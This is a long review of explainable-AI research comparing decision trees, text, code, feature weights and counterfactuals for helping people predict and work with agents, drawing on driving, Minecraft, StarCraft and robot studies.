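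Besch and colleagues tested the explanations and suggested remedies on 40 prepared situations, running each three times. The system was always right about whether an object was missing from the robot's picture of the scene, but it identified the unmet condition correctly only 79% of the time. Many of these failures came from object names. For example, the robot's records listed a kitchen cabinet by its product name, "ikea_bagganas", and the language model sometimes took it for an IKEA bag. Adding a glossary of such terms raised the accuracy to 92%. These figures measure how often the explanations matched reference answers. Besch and colleagues have not yet run a user study, so it isn't known whether hearing the explanations helps people predict what the robot will do.

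### One crash in six formats

The same crash can look quite different depending on the explanation format. Here it is as a decision tree, with capitals and double lines marking the path the car took:

```
Is the gap ahead under 30 m?
|-- no  --> hold speed
|== YES (18 m)
    Is the left lane clear?
    |-- yes --> move left
    |== NO
        Is the right lane clear?
        |-- yes --> move right
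        |== NO  ==> HOLD SPEED (crash)
```

A paragraph explaining the decision could read: "When the gap ahead is under 30 m, the car moves left if the left lane is clear, moves right if only the right lane is clear, and holds its speed if neither is clear. The gap was 18 m and both lanes were blocked, so the car held its speed."

As if-else code, the rules take six lines:

```
if gap < 30:
    if left_clear:     move_left()
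    elif right_clear:  move_right()
    else:              hold_speed()   # crash: gap = 18
else:
    hold_speed()
```

Feature weights give each fact a share of the credit for the decision. One standard way to compute them, Shapley values, comes from game theory. It reveals the facts one at a time, records how much each one changes the probability of the action, and averages over every possible order. Suppose that short gaps, blocked left lanes and blocked right lanes each occur half the time, independently of one another. With no facts revealed, the chance that the car holds its speed is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625. If the short gap comes first, it lowers that chance to 0.25, a change of −0.375. If it comes second, the change is −0.25 (from 0.75 to 0.5), and if it comes last there is no change. The average is −0.21. The same calculation for the lanes gives the full list:

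| Fact | Weight toward "hold speed" |
|---|---|
| Left lane blocked | +0.29 |
| Right lane blocked | +0.29 |
| Gap under 30 m | −0.21 |

These weights are correct but easy to misread. A viewer might reasonably think that clearing one lane would have made the car only somewhat less likely to hold its speed, when in fact it would certainly have changed lanes. She may also wonder why the short gap counts against holding speed, since it looks like the obvious cause of the crash.

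The rules are deterministic, so a confidence score for "hold speed" would be 100%, as it would be every time the car drives well.

The last format is a counterfactual, a statement of what would have happened if something had been different, such as "Had the right lane been clear, the car would have moved right." This is short, true and easy to grasp, but it leaves out the left lane, so the viewer has to guess whether that lane mattered.

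| Format | Facts used | Test that sent it wrong | What would have changed the action | Other cases with the same fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree with its path marked | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Paragraph | Yes | Yes, after some working out | Yes, after some working out | Yes, after some working out |
| If-else code | Yes | Yes, for those who read code | Yes, for those who read code | Yes, for those who read code |
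| Feature weights | Yes | No | Only roughly | No |
| Confidence score | No | No | No | No |
| Counterfactual | One of three | Only by implication | One change | No |

The tree, the paragraph and the code do well here largely because they are global explanations, while the other three describe a single decision. A paragraph about one decision ("The car held speed because both lanes were blocked") would do little better than the counterfactual.

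Even the tree's "yes" in the last column needs qualifying, because cases that reach the same leaf (the end of a path) all get the same action but don't all end in a crash. For example, holding speed 29 m behind a vehicle travelling at the same speed is harmless. The leaf therefore shows the viewer only roughly where the error boundary is.

Developers can also combine formats. Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, propose pairing explanations so that one compensates for what people might wrongly infer from the other. For example, the counterfactual would complement the feature weights by correcting the impression that clearing one lane makes only a modest difference.

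### Why a tree might be easier to use

The tree, the paragraph and the code contain the same rules, so any advantage of the tree has to lie in how easily people can use it. In *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, Larkin and Simon (1987) call two representations *informationally equivalent* if a person can infer everything in either one from the other. The two are also *computationally equivalent* if whatever is quick and easy to infer from one is quick and easy to infer from the other.

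Larkin and Simon divide the use of a representation into searching for the relevant items, recognising them, and drawing an inference. Text presents items in a single sequence, so those a reader needs together may be far apart, while a diagram can put them in the same place. One of their geometry problems had 48 items to search, so finding one took 24 checks on average. Finding the ten items needed for a geometrical rule took about 240 checks if the solver looked for each separately. In the diagram, those ten items were at one or two locations, which cut the search to between 24 and 48 checks. The diagram also made recognition easier, but the inferences were the same. These numbers come from a theoretical model of problem solving, not from timing people.

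This account suggests that a tree has three advantages for explaining the crash. First, the viewer has only one path to trace and can ignore the rest of the tree. Second, she can compare each step with what she expected and find where the car's decision differs from hers. She agrees that the gap is short and that both lanes are blocked, but then finds "hold speed" where she expected "brake". Third, the alternatives are next to the path. The branch for a clear right lane starts at the same test, so she can see what the car would have done if that lane had been clear.

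The viewer has to do more of this work when she reads the paragraph. Unlike the tree, the paragraph is also ambiguous, because the first "otherwise" could refer to a blocked left lane or to a gap of 30 m or more. A viewer who picks the wrong reading will expect the car to drift right on an open road. More careful wording could remove the ambiguity but would make the paragraph longer. In the code, indentation removes it, which fits Larkin and Simon's remark that an outline can preserve a hierarchy even though it is text.

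Larkin and Simon acknowledge that diagrams don't always help. A badly arranged diagram may separate items the reader needs together, and even a good one is useless to someone who hasn't learned to read it. They use this lack of training to explain why, as physics professors often complain, students refuse to draw diagrams.

Flowcharts, like decision trees, display tests and the branches that follow from them, so research on flowcharts is the closest thing to an early test of these ideas. *Experimental investigations of the utility of detailed flowcharts in programming* (Shneiderman, Mayer and colleagues, 1977) found no statistically significant difference between people who had flowcharts and people who didn't, in a series of controlled experiments on writing, understanding, debugging and modifying programs. In *Flowcharts versus program design languages* (1983), software designers produced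 better and more detailed designs in a program design language, a structured form of text, than in flowcharts. The flowchart designs contained more abbreviations, apparently to save space.

Scanlan (1989), in *Structured flowcharts outperform pseudocode*, reached the opposite conclusion about comprehension. He gave students three algorithms of varying complexity, as flowcharts or as pseudocode (an informal version of program code), and found that flowcharts had a large advantage even for the simplest one. According to a post on the blog Modeling Languages, the advantage in reading time grew with complexity, and Scanlan thought that flaws in earlier research might have hidden the advantage.

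Ranger (1990), in *Comments, with reply, on 'Structured flowcharts outperform pseudocode'*, objected that none of the three algorithms contained a loop, so Scanlan had tested only a restricted part of what real programs do. This objection is serious for programmers but matters much less for decision trees, which have no loops and consist entirely of the conditional logic that Scanlan tested. Scanlan's experiment is therefore closer to the case of the car than the earlier null results are, although his students were studying an algorithm and not trying to find out why an agent had failed.

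Experience may explain some of the disagreement. Andrzejewska and Kotoniak (2020), in *Development of Program Comprehension Skills by Novice Programmers*, followed 21 beginners over six months and let them choose between a flowchart and code for one of the tasks. Most chose the flowchart in the early stages and code in the last stage. This suggests that diagrams appeal less to people as they learn to read code, but the study can't show which format worked better because the students chose for themselves.

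The content of an explanation can also matter more than its layout. *Control Flow and Data Structure Documentation* (Shneiderman, 1982) tested how well people understood a 223-line program with different kinds of documentation. Information about how the program stored its data helped more than information about the order of its steps, whether it was presented as text or as a diagram. For the invented car, the equivalent might be a definition of "clear". If the car counts a lane as blocked whenever there is a vehicle within 50 m, a viewer who doesn't know this will misjudge many cases that look simple in the tree, and redrawing the tree without the definition won't help her.

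Tambwekar and Gombolay tested a decision tree as an explanation of an AI, which none of these studies did. Their participants predicted the simulated car's actions better from a tree than from text.

### Where a tree can fail

Kulesza and colleagues (2013) borrow two terms from logic to judge an explanation. It is *sound* to the extent that its contents are true of the system ("nothing but the truth"), and *complete* to the extent that it covers the whole system ("the whole truth"). Chakraborti and colleagues instead call an explanation complete if it is enough to make one plan look best. An explanation must also be *comprehensible*, since a sound and complete one is no use to someone who can't understand it.

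Large trees are hard to take in. A full tree with *d* tests on every path has 2ᵈ leaves, so it has 8 leaves at depth 3 and 1,024 at depth 10. The invented car's tree has only four because some of its paths end early. A single path grows only from three tests to ten, so a person can still trace one failure through a large tree. Finding the other cases that share the fault is harder, because the fault may appear on many leaves. Suppose the car's tree began with three extra tests, for rain, darkness and roadworks, and then applied the old rules in every combination. The missing "brake" would appear in eight places, and a viewer who traced one crash on a dry night might think the fault occurred only on dry nights.

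Cutting branches makes a tree smaller but less complete, so another option is to let people open one branch at a time. In *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* (2026), participants given a detailed explanation in steps took in significantly more than those given a summary, and reported a similar mental load. The same detail shown all at once didn't consistently lead to better critiques than a summary did. Those explanations described an AI system's training data, so it is only a guess that showing a tree in steps would work equally well.

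A tree also has to use concepts the person knows. Anyone who drives understands "Is the left lane clear?" A learning algorithm might instead produce a test such as "Is 0.7 × gap − 1.3 × closing speed below 4.1?", which may lead to better driving but gives the viewer little to compare with her own judgement. The cabinet name "ikea_bagganas" caused a smaller problem of the same kind when a language model misunderstood it.

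The most serious problem concerns soundness. Many modern agents choose their actions with a neural network, which has no tree inside it to display. Developers can *distil* the network into a tree by running it on many situations, recording its actions, and training a tree to imitate them. But people then see an explanation of the tree, while the network does the driving. Tambwekar and Gombolay call this a critical flaw. High average agreement doesn't remove it. A tree that matches the network in 990 out of 1,000 situations sounds reliable, but if ten of the situations ended in a crash, the tree could be wrong about every one of them. (The written reasoning of language models raises a similar doubt.)

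Kulesza and colleagues used distilled trees to test what happens when explanations become less sound. Their recommender chose songs by combining 100 decision trees. Some of the 17 participants saw a sample of the real trees, others saw a single tree trained to imitate all 100, and others saw an imitation with only one test. The researchers also varied completeness, or how much of the rest of the system they explained. They scored each participant's mental model by subtracting incorrect statements from correct ones. Participants with the soundest and most complete explanations achieved three of the top four scores. Most of those with medium soundness and completeness scored near the bottom, although the researchers had expected that combination to work best. When soundness was very low, participants found the explanations more demanding and lost trust in them. Kulesza and colleagues concluded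 that completeness mattered more than soundness, but with about four people in each group, the results are only suggestive.

A *differentiable decision tree* avoids distillation by making the tree itself the thing that learns. An ordinary tree is difficult to train in the same way as a neural network, because a test has only two outcomes and a tiny change to its threshold usually has no effect. A differentiable tree replaces each yes-or-no test with a smooth one. For the invented car, the weight on the "under 30 m" branch could be:

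p = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.25 × (30 − gap)))

At a gap of 18 m, p is 0.95, so the tree takes its action almost entirely from that branch. At 31 m, p is 0.44, and the tree mixes the actions from both branches. Because p changes gradually, training can adjust the threshold, steepness and leaf actions in many small steps, as with a neural network. Afterwards, developers can turn the smooth tests back into yes-or-no tests and draw the result as an ordinary tree.

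That last step can reintroduce the problem. At 31 m, the smooth tree still gives 44% of the weight to the branch for short gaps, but the drawn tree gives it none. The drawing is perfectly sound only if the car also drives by the yes-or-no version, and developers have to check that this version still drives well. Tambwekar and Gombolay avoided this in their experiment by choosing the car's policy from a set of 200 that people had specified as trees. All four of their formats were therefore perfectly sound and complete, so the experiment compares the formats fairly but doesn't show how readable a learned tree would be.

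Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015), in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, also advise against explaining a neural network as if it were a decision tree, and suggest choosing a model that needs little simplification. In their approach, *explanatory debugging*, the system explains each prediction and the user explains any correction back to it. Explanations should be as sound and complete as possible without overwhelming people. Corrections should be reversible, and the system should always honour them and show their effects, however small.

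Their prototype, EluciDebug, sorted messages into folders for topics such as hockey and baseball. It showed the words behind each prediction, with the most influential in the largest type. Users could adjust a word's importance directly. This improved participants' understanding of the system by 52% and let them correct its mistakes up to twice as efficiently as people with a conventional version. EluciDebug used a simple classifier based on word counts, so this is evidence for sound explanations that people can edit, not for trees in particular. On the invented car's tree, the equivalent edit would be to replace "hold speed" with "brake" on the leaf where the crash happened. That would change what the car does in every case that reaches that leaf and no others.

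## Do people predict an agent better from a decision tree than from text or code?

The highway experiment by Tambwekar and Gombolay comes closest to testing this question directly. They recruited 231 people online, paid them $4 each for about 18 minutes' work, and gave each person one of four explanations of the same car. All four described the same policy, a decision tree with three tests on every path and eight leaves. One group saw the tree itself, a second read a paragraph that a simple text generator had produced from it ("basic text"), a third read an indented version of that paragraph with simpler wording ("modified text"), and a fourth read a set of if-else statements ("program").

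Within each group, some participants had seen the video of the crash and others the video of the successful finish, making eight combinations of video and format. They could replay their video at any time. Each person made predictions for four short clips, first without the explanation and then with it. The options were sequences of actions, such as "move right and speed up" or "maintain speed and crash into the car ahead", so a correct answer required getting more than one action right.

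### How the score works

Tambwekar and Gombolay counted correct predictions, and also calculated a score that takes confidence into account:

score = Σ cₐ,ᵢ δₐ,ᵢ − Σ c_b,ᵢ δ_b,ᵢ

The sums run over the four clips (i = 1 to 4). The letter *a* marks predictions made after the explanation, and *b* marks those made before it. δ is +1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one. The confidence rating, c, goes from 0.2 ("not confident at all") to 1 ("extremely confident") in steps of 0.2.

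Here is the calculation for an invented participant, Carla:

| Clip | Before the explanation | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right, moderately confident: +0.6 | Right, very confident: +0.8 |
| 2 | Wrong, very confident: −0.8 | Right, moderately confident: +0.6 |
| 3 | Wrong, slightly confident: −0.4 | Wrong, moderately confident: −0.6 |
| 4 | Right, slightly confident: +0.4 | Right, very confident: +0.8 |
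| Total | −0.2 | +1.6 |

Carla's score is 1.6 − (−0.2) = 1.8, on a scale from −8 to +8. Most of it comes from the second clip, where she replaced a confident wrong answer with a right one. On the third clip she became more confident in a wrong answer, which lowered her score by 0.2.

The score can also rise when a person's predictions don't change. Someone who got all four clips right both times, but went from slightly to extremely confident, would score 4 × 0.6 = 2.4, more than Carla. So the number of correct answers is a useful check.

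No participants repeated the predictions without an explanation, so part of any gain could come from having a second try. That part should be about the same for all four formats, so comparing formats is more reliable than judging any one format by its gain.

### The tree's lead, and who it applied to

By a simple count of correct predictions, readers of the basic text got 1.14 fewer of the four right than readers of the tree, and readers of the modified text got 1.26 fewer. These differences are large for a four-question test but imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5 to 2 predictions for the modified text. The modified text's simpler wording and indentation apparently didn't help people predict what the car would do.

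The tree and the program both beat the modified text on the confidence-weighted score, the tree by 2.5 points and the program by 1.4. Tambwekar and Gombolay don't report a significant difference between the tree and the program, so their results favour the tree over text but don't show whether it is better than code.

Only 46 of the 231 participants reported any computer-science experience. The tree and the program still led the modified text among people with little experience, but by less than among those 46. The tree's lead was 2.16 points smaller, and the program's was 1.44 points smaller.

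How much of the lead remained depends on whom the 2.5-point estimate describes. If it describes the average participant, the tree's lead was about 2.1 points among inexperienced participants and 4.2 among experienced ones. But when a regression lets the effect of format vary with experience, the main estimate often describes one reference group. If that group was the experienced participants, then among everyone else the tree led by only 0.36 points (2.52 − 2.16) and the program had no lead.

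The standard errors suggest the second reading is closer to the truth. The difference in correct predictions between the tree and the modified text has a standard error of 0.374. With about 58 people per format, an error that large would require participants' totals to have a standard deviation of about 2. Totals between 0 and 4 can vary that much only if half the participants got everything right and the other half everything wrong. If the comparison rested on the 46 experienced participants, or about 12 per format, the standard deviation would be a much more ordinary 0.9.

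This is an inference from the published estimates, and other features of the statistical model could also have inflated the errors. If it is correct, the tree had a large advantage mainly for a few dozen people with some background in computing, and the tree and the modified text may have worked about equally well for the other 185. This is plausible because people who have studied programming have probably seen many trees and flowcharts. Participants also rated their own experience, and Tambwekar and Gombolay suggest replacing that rating with a short competency quiz.

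### What difference did the crash make?

Participants who had watched the car crash reported a worse attitude toward using the agent than those who had watched it finish. The attitude questions included whether using the agent would be pleasant. The crash had no detectable effect on ratings of usefulness, ease of use or intention to use the agent. It may have lowered trust, but the trust data violated the assumptions of the statistical test, so Tambwekar and Gombolay draw no conclusion about it.

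Watching the crash didn't detectably change the prediction score either. The abstract of the 2024 paper is broader than these results, since it lists watching the crash among the factors that can affect both how people perceive an explanation and how useful it is. Only one of the five rating measures showed an effect on perception, and there is no evidence that watching the crash affected usefulness in the sense of better predictions.

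The score is also a poor measure of whether the crash taught people anything, because everyone watched the video before the first round of predictions. The null result concerns only whether people who had seen the crash gained more or less from the explanation than people who hadn't. Tambwekar and Gombolay cite a parallel study, on explanations of single moves, in which people who first saw the agent fail later made less accurate decisions.

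To test how people revise their understanding of an agent after an explained failure, researchers would have to show the crash and an explanation of it between the two rounds of predictions. In the highway experiment, the explanation described the whole policy and didn't mark the path that led to the crash. Participants also received it with the second round, so they could do well by finding the right branch for each clip, without remembering anything.

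Nobody retested the participants later. Tambwekar and Gombolay propose a study lasting several days, with harder tasks each day, to find out whether people get used to a format they dislike at first.

The experiment is also limited by the size of its tree, which had eight leaves and fit easily on a screen. The trees that agents learn for themselves can be far larger, because small ones often perform worse. The experiment therefore can't show at what size a tree stops being easier to use than a paragraph, or whether the paragraph becomes unreadable sooner.

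### The format people like and the format that helps

Participants rated the modified text as more useful than the tree or the program, even though it had a lower prediction score than both. They rated the tree and both texts as easier to use than the program. The format made no detectable difference to trust.

The mismatch may have arisen because participants could not check how well they were doing. Tambwekar and Gombolay describe no step in which people learned whether their predictions were right. When the questionnaire asked whether the agent "will improve my performance", participants had to judge by how helpful the explanation felt.

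Experience may also explain some of the mismatch. If inexperienced participants predicted about as well from the modified text as from the tree, their preference for the text was reasonable. Participants rated the text more useful than the program, but the gap narrowed as computer-science experience increased. The overall ratings may therefore reflect the preferences of the inexperienced majority, while the prediction results depend heavily on the experienced minority.

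The participants' comments show how much individuals differed. One said that the program made them "second guess" their initial choice, and another called it "functionally useless". A reader of the modified text complained that it had separate statements for left and right when one sentence could have covered both. In their 2023 preprint, Tambwekar and Gombolay quote someone who struggled with the tree and wanted animated instructions added to the video. Participants' self-reported learning style had no significant effect on predictions or ratings, so the differences weren't simply between visual and verbal learners.

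Letting users choose their favourite format may therefore leave some of them with a less useful one. Tambwekar and Gombolay describe a later study of an assistant that adapted its explanations to each user. People followed its wrong advice less often when it balanced their preferences against their performance than when it adapted to their preferences alone.

Preference is still the main evidence for some newer methods. *Understanding Your Agent* (2023) and *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) both describe a way to turn a tree into ordinary prose. Software distils the agent into a tree and finds the path that the current situation takes through it, and a language model puts that path into words. In the 2023 experiments, laypeople significantly preferred the resulting explanations to those from baseline methods. This could combine the precision of a tree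 with the appeal of text, but the highway results show why it also needs a prediction test. The text is only a local explanation, and a distilled tree may not match the agent. (Studies in which people say they like a structured layout for a language model's reasoning need a similar check.)

Experts may prefer trees where laypeople prefer text. *Human-Centered design requirements for clinical decision support in cardiac surgery perfusion* (Seelam, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that four perfusionists, the clinicians who run the heart-lung machine during cardiac surgery, compared three explanations of an imagined AI's recommendations and preferred a decision tree to a table of probabilities or a counterfactual. One said, "It allows me to construct my own decision making as well". This is close to the theoretical argument that trees help because a person can compare each step with her own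 judgement. The perfusionists also asked for colours to mark the relevant path, branches with more than two options, and access to the tree after surgery as well as during it.

This doesn't contradict the highway ratings, because the perfusionists had no written version of the full rules to choose instead. Seelam and colleagues also didn't test whether the tree helped anyone make a decision. Clinical experts on the research team wrote the recommendations and explanations by hand, and no working AI was involved. In a later stage, five perfusionists completed 84% of a set of tasks with the prototype, such as finding patient information and asking for an explanation. That figure measures how easily they could use the interface, and it can't be used to compare formats because the interface showed only trees by then. The study's eight participants were all unpaid volunteers, who may have been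 unusually interested in AI.

### Experiments that measured something else

There seems to be no direct replication of the highway experiment. Recent work has made other comparisons. For example, Fernandes and Sardinha's *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* compares text and audio explanations from an agent's learned policy. Experiments in the game Minecraft have tested whether knowing an agent's rules helps people work with it, rather than whether they can predict it.

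Pynadath, Gurney and Wang (2022), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Human-Robot Teams*, studied decision-tree explanations in a simulated search of 45 buildings. A robot entered each building first and advised the participant whether to put on protective gear. Putting on the gear took a little time, but meeting a threat without it caused a much longer delay. The robot had learned its policy by reinforcement learning and made the same five mistakes for everyone, two of them deadly. Some participants got no explanation, some got an explanation of each decision, and some got both that and an explanation of how the robot was learning. No participants saw the same rules as text or code, so the experiment can't show whether the tree format itself made a difference.

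In *Comparing Psychometric and Behavioral Predictors of Compliance During Human-AI Interactions*, Gurney, Pynadath and Wang (2023) later reanalysed the data from 148 of these participants. The type of explanation accounted for about 4% of the variation in how often people followed the robot's advice, just short of statistical significance. The robot made its first mistake in the sixth building. Participants who followed its advice in the seventh followed it about 19 percentage points more often in the remaining 38 than those who did not. Adding that choice to the statistical model raised the explained variation from 4% to 22%.

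However, compliance is a crude measure of understanding. If an explanation helped people both follow good advice and reject bad advice, the two changes would partly cancel out in the average compliance rate.

*My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* (2023), an experiment with a similar robot, also suggests that explanations can help people cope with a fault. One version of the robot had a faulty camera, so it missed any threat it could detect only by sight. Some participants learned only how confident the robot was, while others learned what two or three of its sensors had picked up. Among people working with the faulty robot, better explanations were associated with better decisions. None of these explanations was a tree, so something else must have helped, perhaps the sensor readings, which could help people work out what the robot was missing.

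*Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Silva, Schrum and colleagues, 2022) compared seven explanation formats, more than any other study here. A virtual agent advised 286 participants on multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, such as where a runner training for a marathon had most likely hurt himself. Participants saw a decision tree, a counterfactual, a sentence naming the most relevant fact, weights for all the facts, similar past cases, probabilities for each answer, the share of experts who chose the answer, or no explanation.

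The researchers found no significant difference between the eight groups in accuracy, completion time or how often people accepted the agent's advice. Participants did rate the formats differently for explainability. Probabilities had the lowest average rating, below even no explanation, the tree was in the middle, and the counterfactual was the only format rated significantly higher than no explanation. As in the highway experiment, ratings were a poor guide to which format improved people's answers, since none clearly did. But with about 36 people per group, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

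A more important reason these results don't refute the highway experiment is that Silva and colleagues told participants a different agent was advising them on each question. Participants therefore had no lasting policy to learn, and what they worked out about one agent's mistake might not apply to the next agent. Each tree also had only three true-or-false checks and justified a single answer rather than describing a general rule. The researchers wrote all the explanations themselves, and when an agent's answer was wrong, they wrote an explanation supporting it.

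This last feature made it possible to test how people react to a tree that supports a mistake. After each question, participants also rated how much they agreed with the agent's suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong, participants who saw the tree agreed with it slightly on average (10.8), while those who saw the fact weights or the single-sentence explanation disagreed slightly (−13.7 and −13.5). Perhaps the tree's orderly series of checks makes a wrong suggestion seem better reasoned than it is.

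Silva and colleagues treat this finding as exploratory because it comes from a single survey item. Their test also treated about five ratings from each person as independent, which makes the difference look more certain than it is. People shown the tree didn't accept significantly more wrong answers than the other groups. Many participants accepted suggestions they had said they disagreed with, so someone who sees that a tree has led to a wrong answer may still accept it.

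## Does understanding the agent's rules make the team perform better?

Participants in the highway experiment only had to predict what the car would do next. Someone working alongside an agent has her own job to do at the same time, and an explanation helps the team only if it changes how she does that job.

*The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, 2022) reports two experiments in the building game Minecraft, one measuring understanding and the other team performance. A player and an agent had to build a four-level house from 89 pieces. The agent could collect wood and stone, make tools and leave materials in a shared chest, but only the player could place blocks. They couldn't talk to each other, but a corner of the player's screen always showed the agent's view of the world.

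The agent followed two small decision trees, each with two tests on every path and four leaves. One tree guessed whether the player was building, chopping or crafting. The other used that guess to choose the agent's next action, and it changed as the house progressed. Because the researchers wrote the trees by hand, the tree on the screen was the agent's actual policy. They compared showing the tree with showing a short status phrase, such as "Craft Axe", which gave only the chosen action.

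### What people learned by watching

In the first experiment, 48 people watched the game without playing it. Each saw about ten minutes with no explanation, ten with the status phrase and ten with the tree, in random order. Every two minutes, the game stopped and they answered multiple-choice questions. This method is called the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, and it normally blanks the screen so that people have to answer from memory.

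*Situation awareness* is a person's grasp of what is going on around her. The human-factors researcher Mica Endsley divides it into three levels, and the test had three questions for each:

| Level | What the questions covered | Status phrase, compared with no explanation | Tree, compared with no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Perception | What the player and the agent are doing now | No clear difference | No clear difference |
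| 2. Comprehension | What the agent can do and which facts its policy uses | Better | Better |
| 3. Projection | What the agent will do next, or would do if the facts were different | No clear difference | Better |

The first row makes sense because everyone could see the agent's view. The tree also beat the phrase on comprehension. Paleja and colleagues report that projection scores were better with the tree than with no explanation, but not that they were better than with the phrase, so the phrase may have helped a little too. The effect on projection was modest, with explanation type accounting for about 8% of the variation in scores after setting aside differences between people (calculated from the published F statistic).

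The third level is close to simulatability. It includes questions such as which facts would make the agent take a particular action. People can read the answers directly from a tree, but not from a phrase naming the current action.

More recent work has found similar gains with other formats. *CausalXRL* (2026) explains agents in a strategy game with graphs of what influences their actions. Participants who had the graph for individual decisions answered more multiple-choice questions correctly, though they didn't always find the feedback loops in the graphs easy to interpret.

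### Faster novices, slower experts

In the second experiment, 30 people with at least 20 hours' experience of Minecraft played the game themselves. Each person first built the house alone, then built it three more times with the agent, once with each type of explanation. The researchers told them they were playing with three different agents, but it was the same one every time. They measured how long each house took to build.

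Paleja and colleagues split the participants into 17 "experts" and 13 "novices" based on two clusters in their solo building times. The novices finished faster with the status phrase than with either the tree or no explanation. The tree gave them no significant advantage over no explanation. The experts were slower when they had an explanation.

So the format people learned most from in the first experiment didn't speed up anyone in the second. This evidence is thin, though, because the researchers made the split after seeing the data, and they report the effect of explanations for each group but not for all 30 people together. They did base the split on a task that came before any explanation, so they didn't sort people by who had benefited. But "novice" is a relative term here, because anyone who took more than ten minutes over the tutorial couldn't take part.

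The slowdown among experts looks like an especially fragile result. The published test has 33 degrees of freedom, which fits 34 measurements, two from each of the 17 experts. One compares the expert's time with the phrase to their time without an explanation, and the other compares their time with the tree to that same baseline. Because they share a baseline, the two measurements aren't independent. If their correlation was 0.5, as a shared baseline alone would tend to produce, the test statistic would fall from 2.09 to about 1.7, below the 2.12 needed for significance with 17 people. This is my reconstruction of the test and could be wrong, but I would not base a design guideline on the slowdown without a replication.

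The experiment also didn't test what players understood while they were building. Pausing the game to ask would have disturbed the work, so the researchers ran two experiments. It is therefore a guess that the experts understood the agent better but were still slower.

### Is it the reading that slows people down?

Paleja and colleagues suggest that experts gained too little useful information to justify the attention it required. The agent was built to be helpful, and an experienced player could probably guess most of what it would do.

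To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a player glances at the explanation 30 times while building. If a phrase takes one second to read and a tree takes four, she spends 30 seconds in total reading the phrase or 120 reading the tree. Suppose also that, with either format, knowing what the agent is fetching saves a novice 120 seconds of duplicated work but saves an expert only 20.

| | With the phrase | With the tree |
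|---|---|---|
| Novice | 90 seconds faster | No change |
| Expert | 10 seconds slower | 100 seconds slower |

That roughly matches the published results. It also implies that the tree should slow experts far more than the phrase does, but the paper doesn't report that comparison.

The paper also reports a test in which half the participants saw only how the agent chose its actions, while the other half also saw how it guessed what they were doing. Experts who saw both explanations were slower than experts who saw only the first. This would be expected if reading explanations takes attention away from the task, since there was twice as much to read.

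But the second panel differed in content as well as length. A player who sees that the agent has inferred she is chopping wood, when she is building a wall, may stop to correct the mistake, which takes time beyond the reading itself. Novices had just as much extra to read, yet they showed no significant difference between one panel and two. Workload ratings should rise if people are overloaded, but they aren't among the significant differences the researchers found. A better test would add a panel of the same length with nothing useful in it, or track where players look.

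Players scored almost the same with spoken explanations as with written ones when Fernandes and Sardinha tested both in the cooking game Overcooked. Speech should help if reading is the problem, because a player can listen while she watches the game. The study had 38 participants, and the agent announced its plans ("I want to put onion in pot") in text or aloud. Constant announcements had overwhelmed people in a pilot, so the final version limited them to certain moments, at most once every six seconds. People with no explanation averaged 125 points and people with either kind averaged 114, a gap that could be due to chance. Several people in the text group said they hadn't noticed the explanations until later sessions, so they can't have spent much time reading them before then.

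Explanations can overload people even when they don't have to divide their attention between reading and acting. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020), in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, asked people to predict an agent's moves in a strategy game that they only watched. Those who saw two kinds of explanation together reported a disproportionately high mental load, and in some situations they predicted worse than everyone else.

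### Working around planted failures

The Minecraft agent had no serious faults, and the researchers had run a 30-person pilot to make it more cooperative. Even a player who understood it perfectly would have changed few decisions, which may matter as much as the effort of reading.

Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021) gave people a much better reason to understand their agent. Their study, *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, came from the explainable-AI programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency, and used a small game built in StarCraft 2. The player has two squads of five marines and must defend a base against three enemies, which arrive in waves. The player can control both squads or hand one to an AI. Each surviving marine is worth 20 points and the base up to 100, so a perfect wave scores 300.

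The researchers planted failures in the AI so that it did badly in about a third of the waves. It stopped attacking and just walked toward the enemy under certain conditions, such as when there was an enemy in the bottom left quarter of the map and the player had an odd number of marines.

It would be hard to work that out by watching. If each condition holds half the time, independently, a player who has noticed the quarter but not the marines sees the AI fail in half the waves with an enemy there and succeed in the other half, for no apparent reason. If she takes back the squad whenever an enemy appears in that quarter, she gives up good help in half of those waves.

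People played alone, then with the AI, and then with the AI again after reviewing a recorded game alongside counterfactual explanations from a system called CAMEL. XAITK's *Counterfactual Explanations for Enhancing Human-Machine Teaming* gives the example that the AI would have moved to location A3 if there had been more than two enemies in the top half. CAMEL derived these explanations from a separate model of the AI, which predicted the AI's actions with over 99% accuracy on test data.

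Participants had better mental models and higher scores after the explanations. Druce and colleagues found no evidence of a significant improvement in either without explanations, even though participants had seen the AI fail. With explanations, participants also became better at choosing when to use the AI and found ways to keep using it. Many moved their own marines to draw enemies out of the bottom left quarter, which prevented the failure. This works even for someone who knows only some of the agent's error boundary and hasn't worked out the part about odd numbers.

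This is the clearest case so far of people using an explained fault to do better in later rounds. It is hard to say how much better they did, because the paper's text gives neither the number of participants nor the size of the gains, and refers readers elsewhere for the full findings. Some of the gain could also be practice, since there was no comparison group that simply played again. Participants also got more than a counterfactual, and any of it might have helped. An experimenter taught them to use the display, they read explanations aloud and reflected on them, and they saw contrasting examples of the AI doing well and badly.

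Even so, several people decided the AI was terrible after a few failures and didn't want to use it. Others understood a correct explanation but rejected it because they thought no human would fail that way. One participant thought the AI was "scared of the big enemies". This looks like the human projection that Dreyfuss and Raux found with maths problems, except that here people kept projecting even after they were given the correct explanation.

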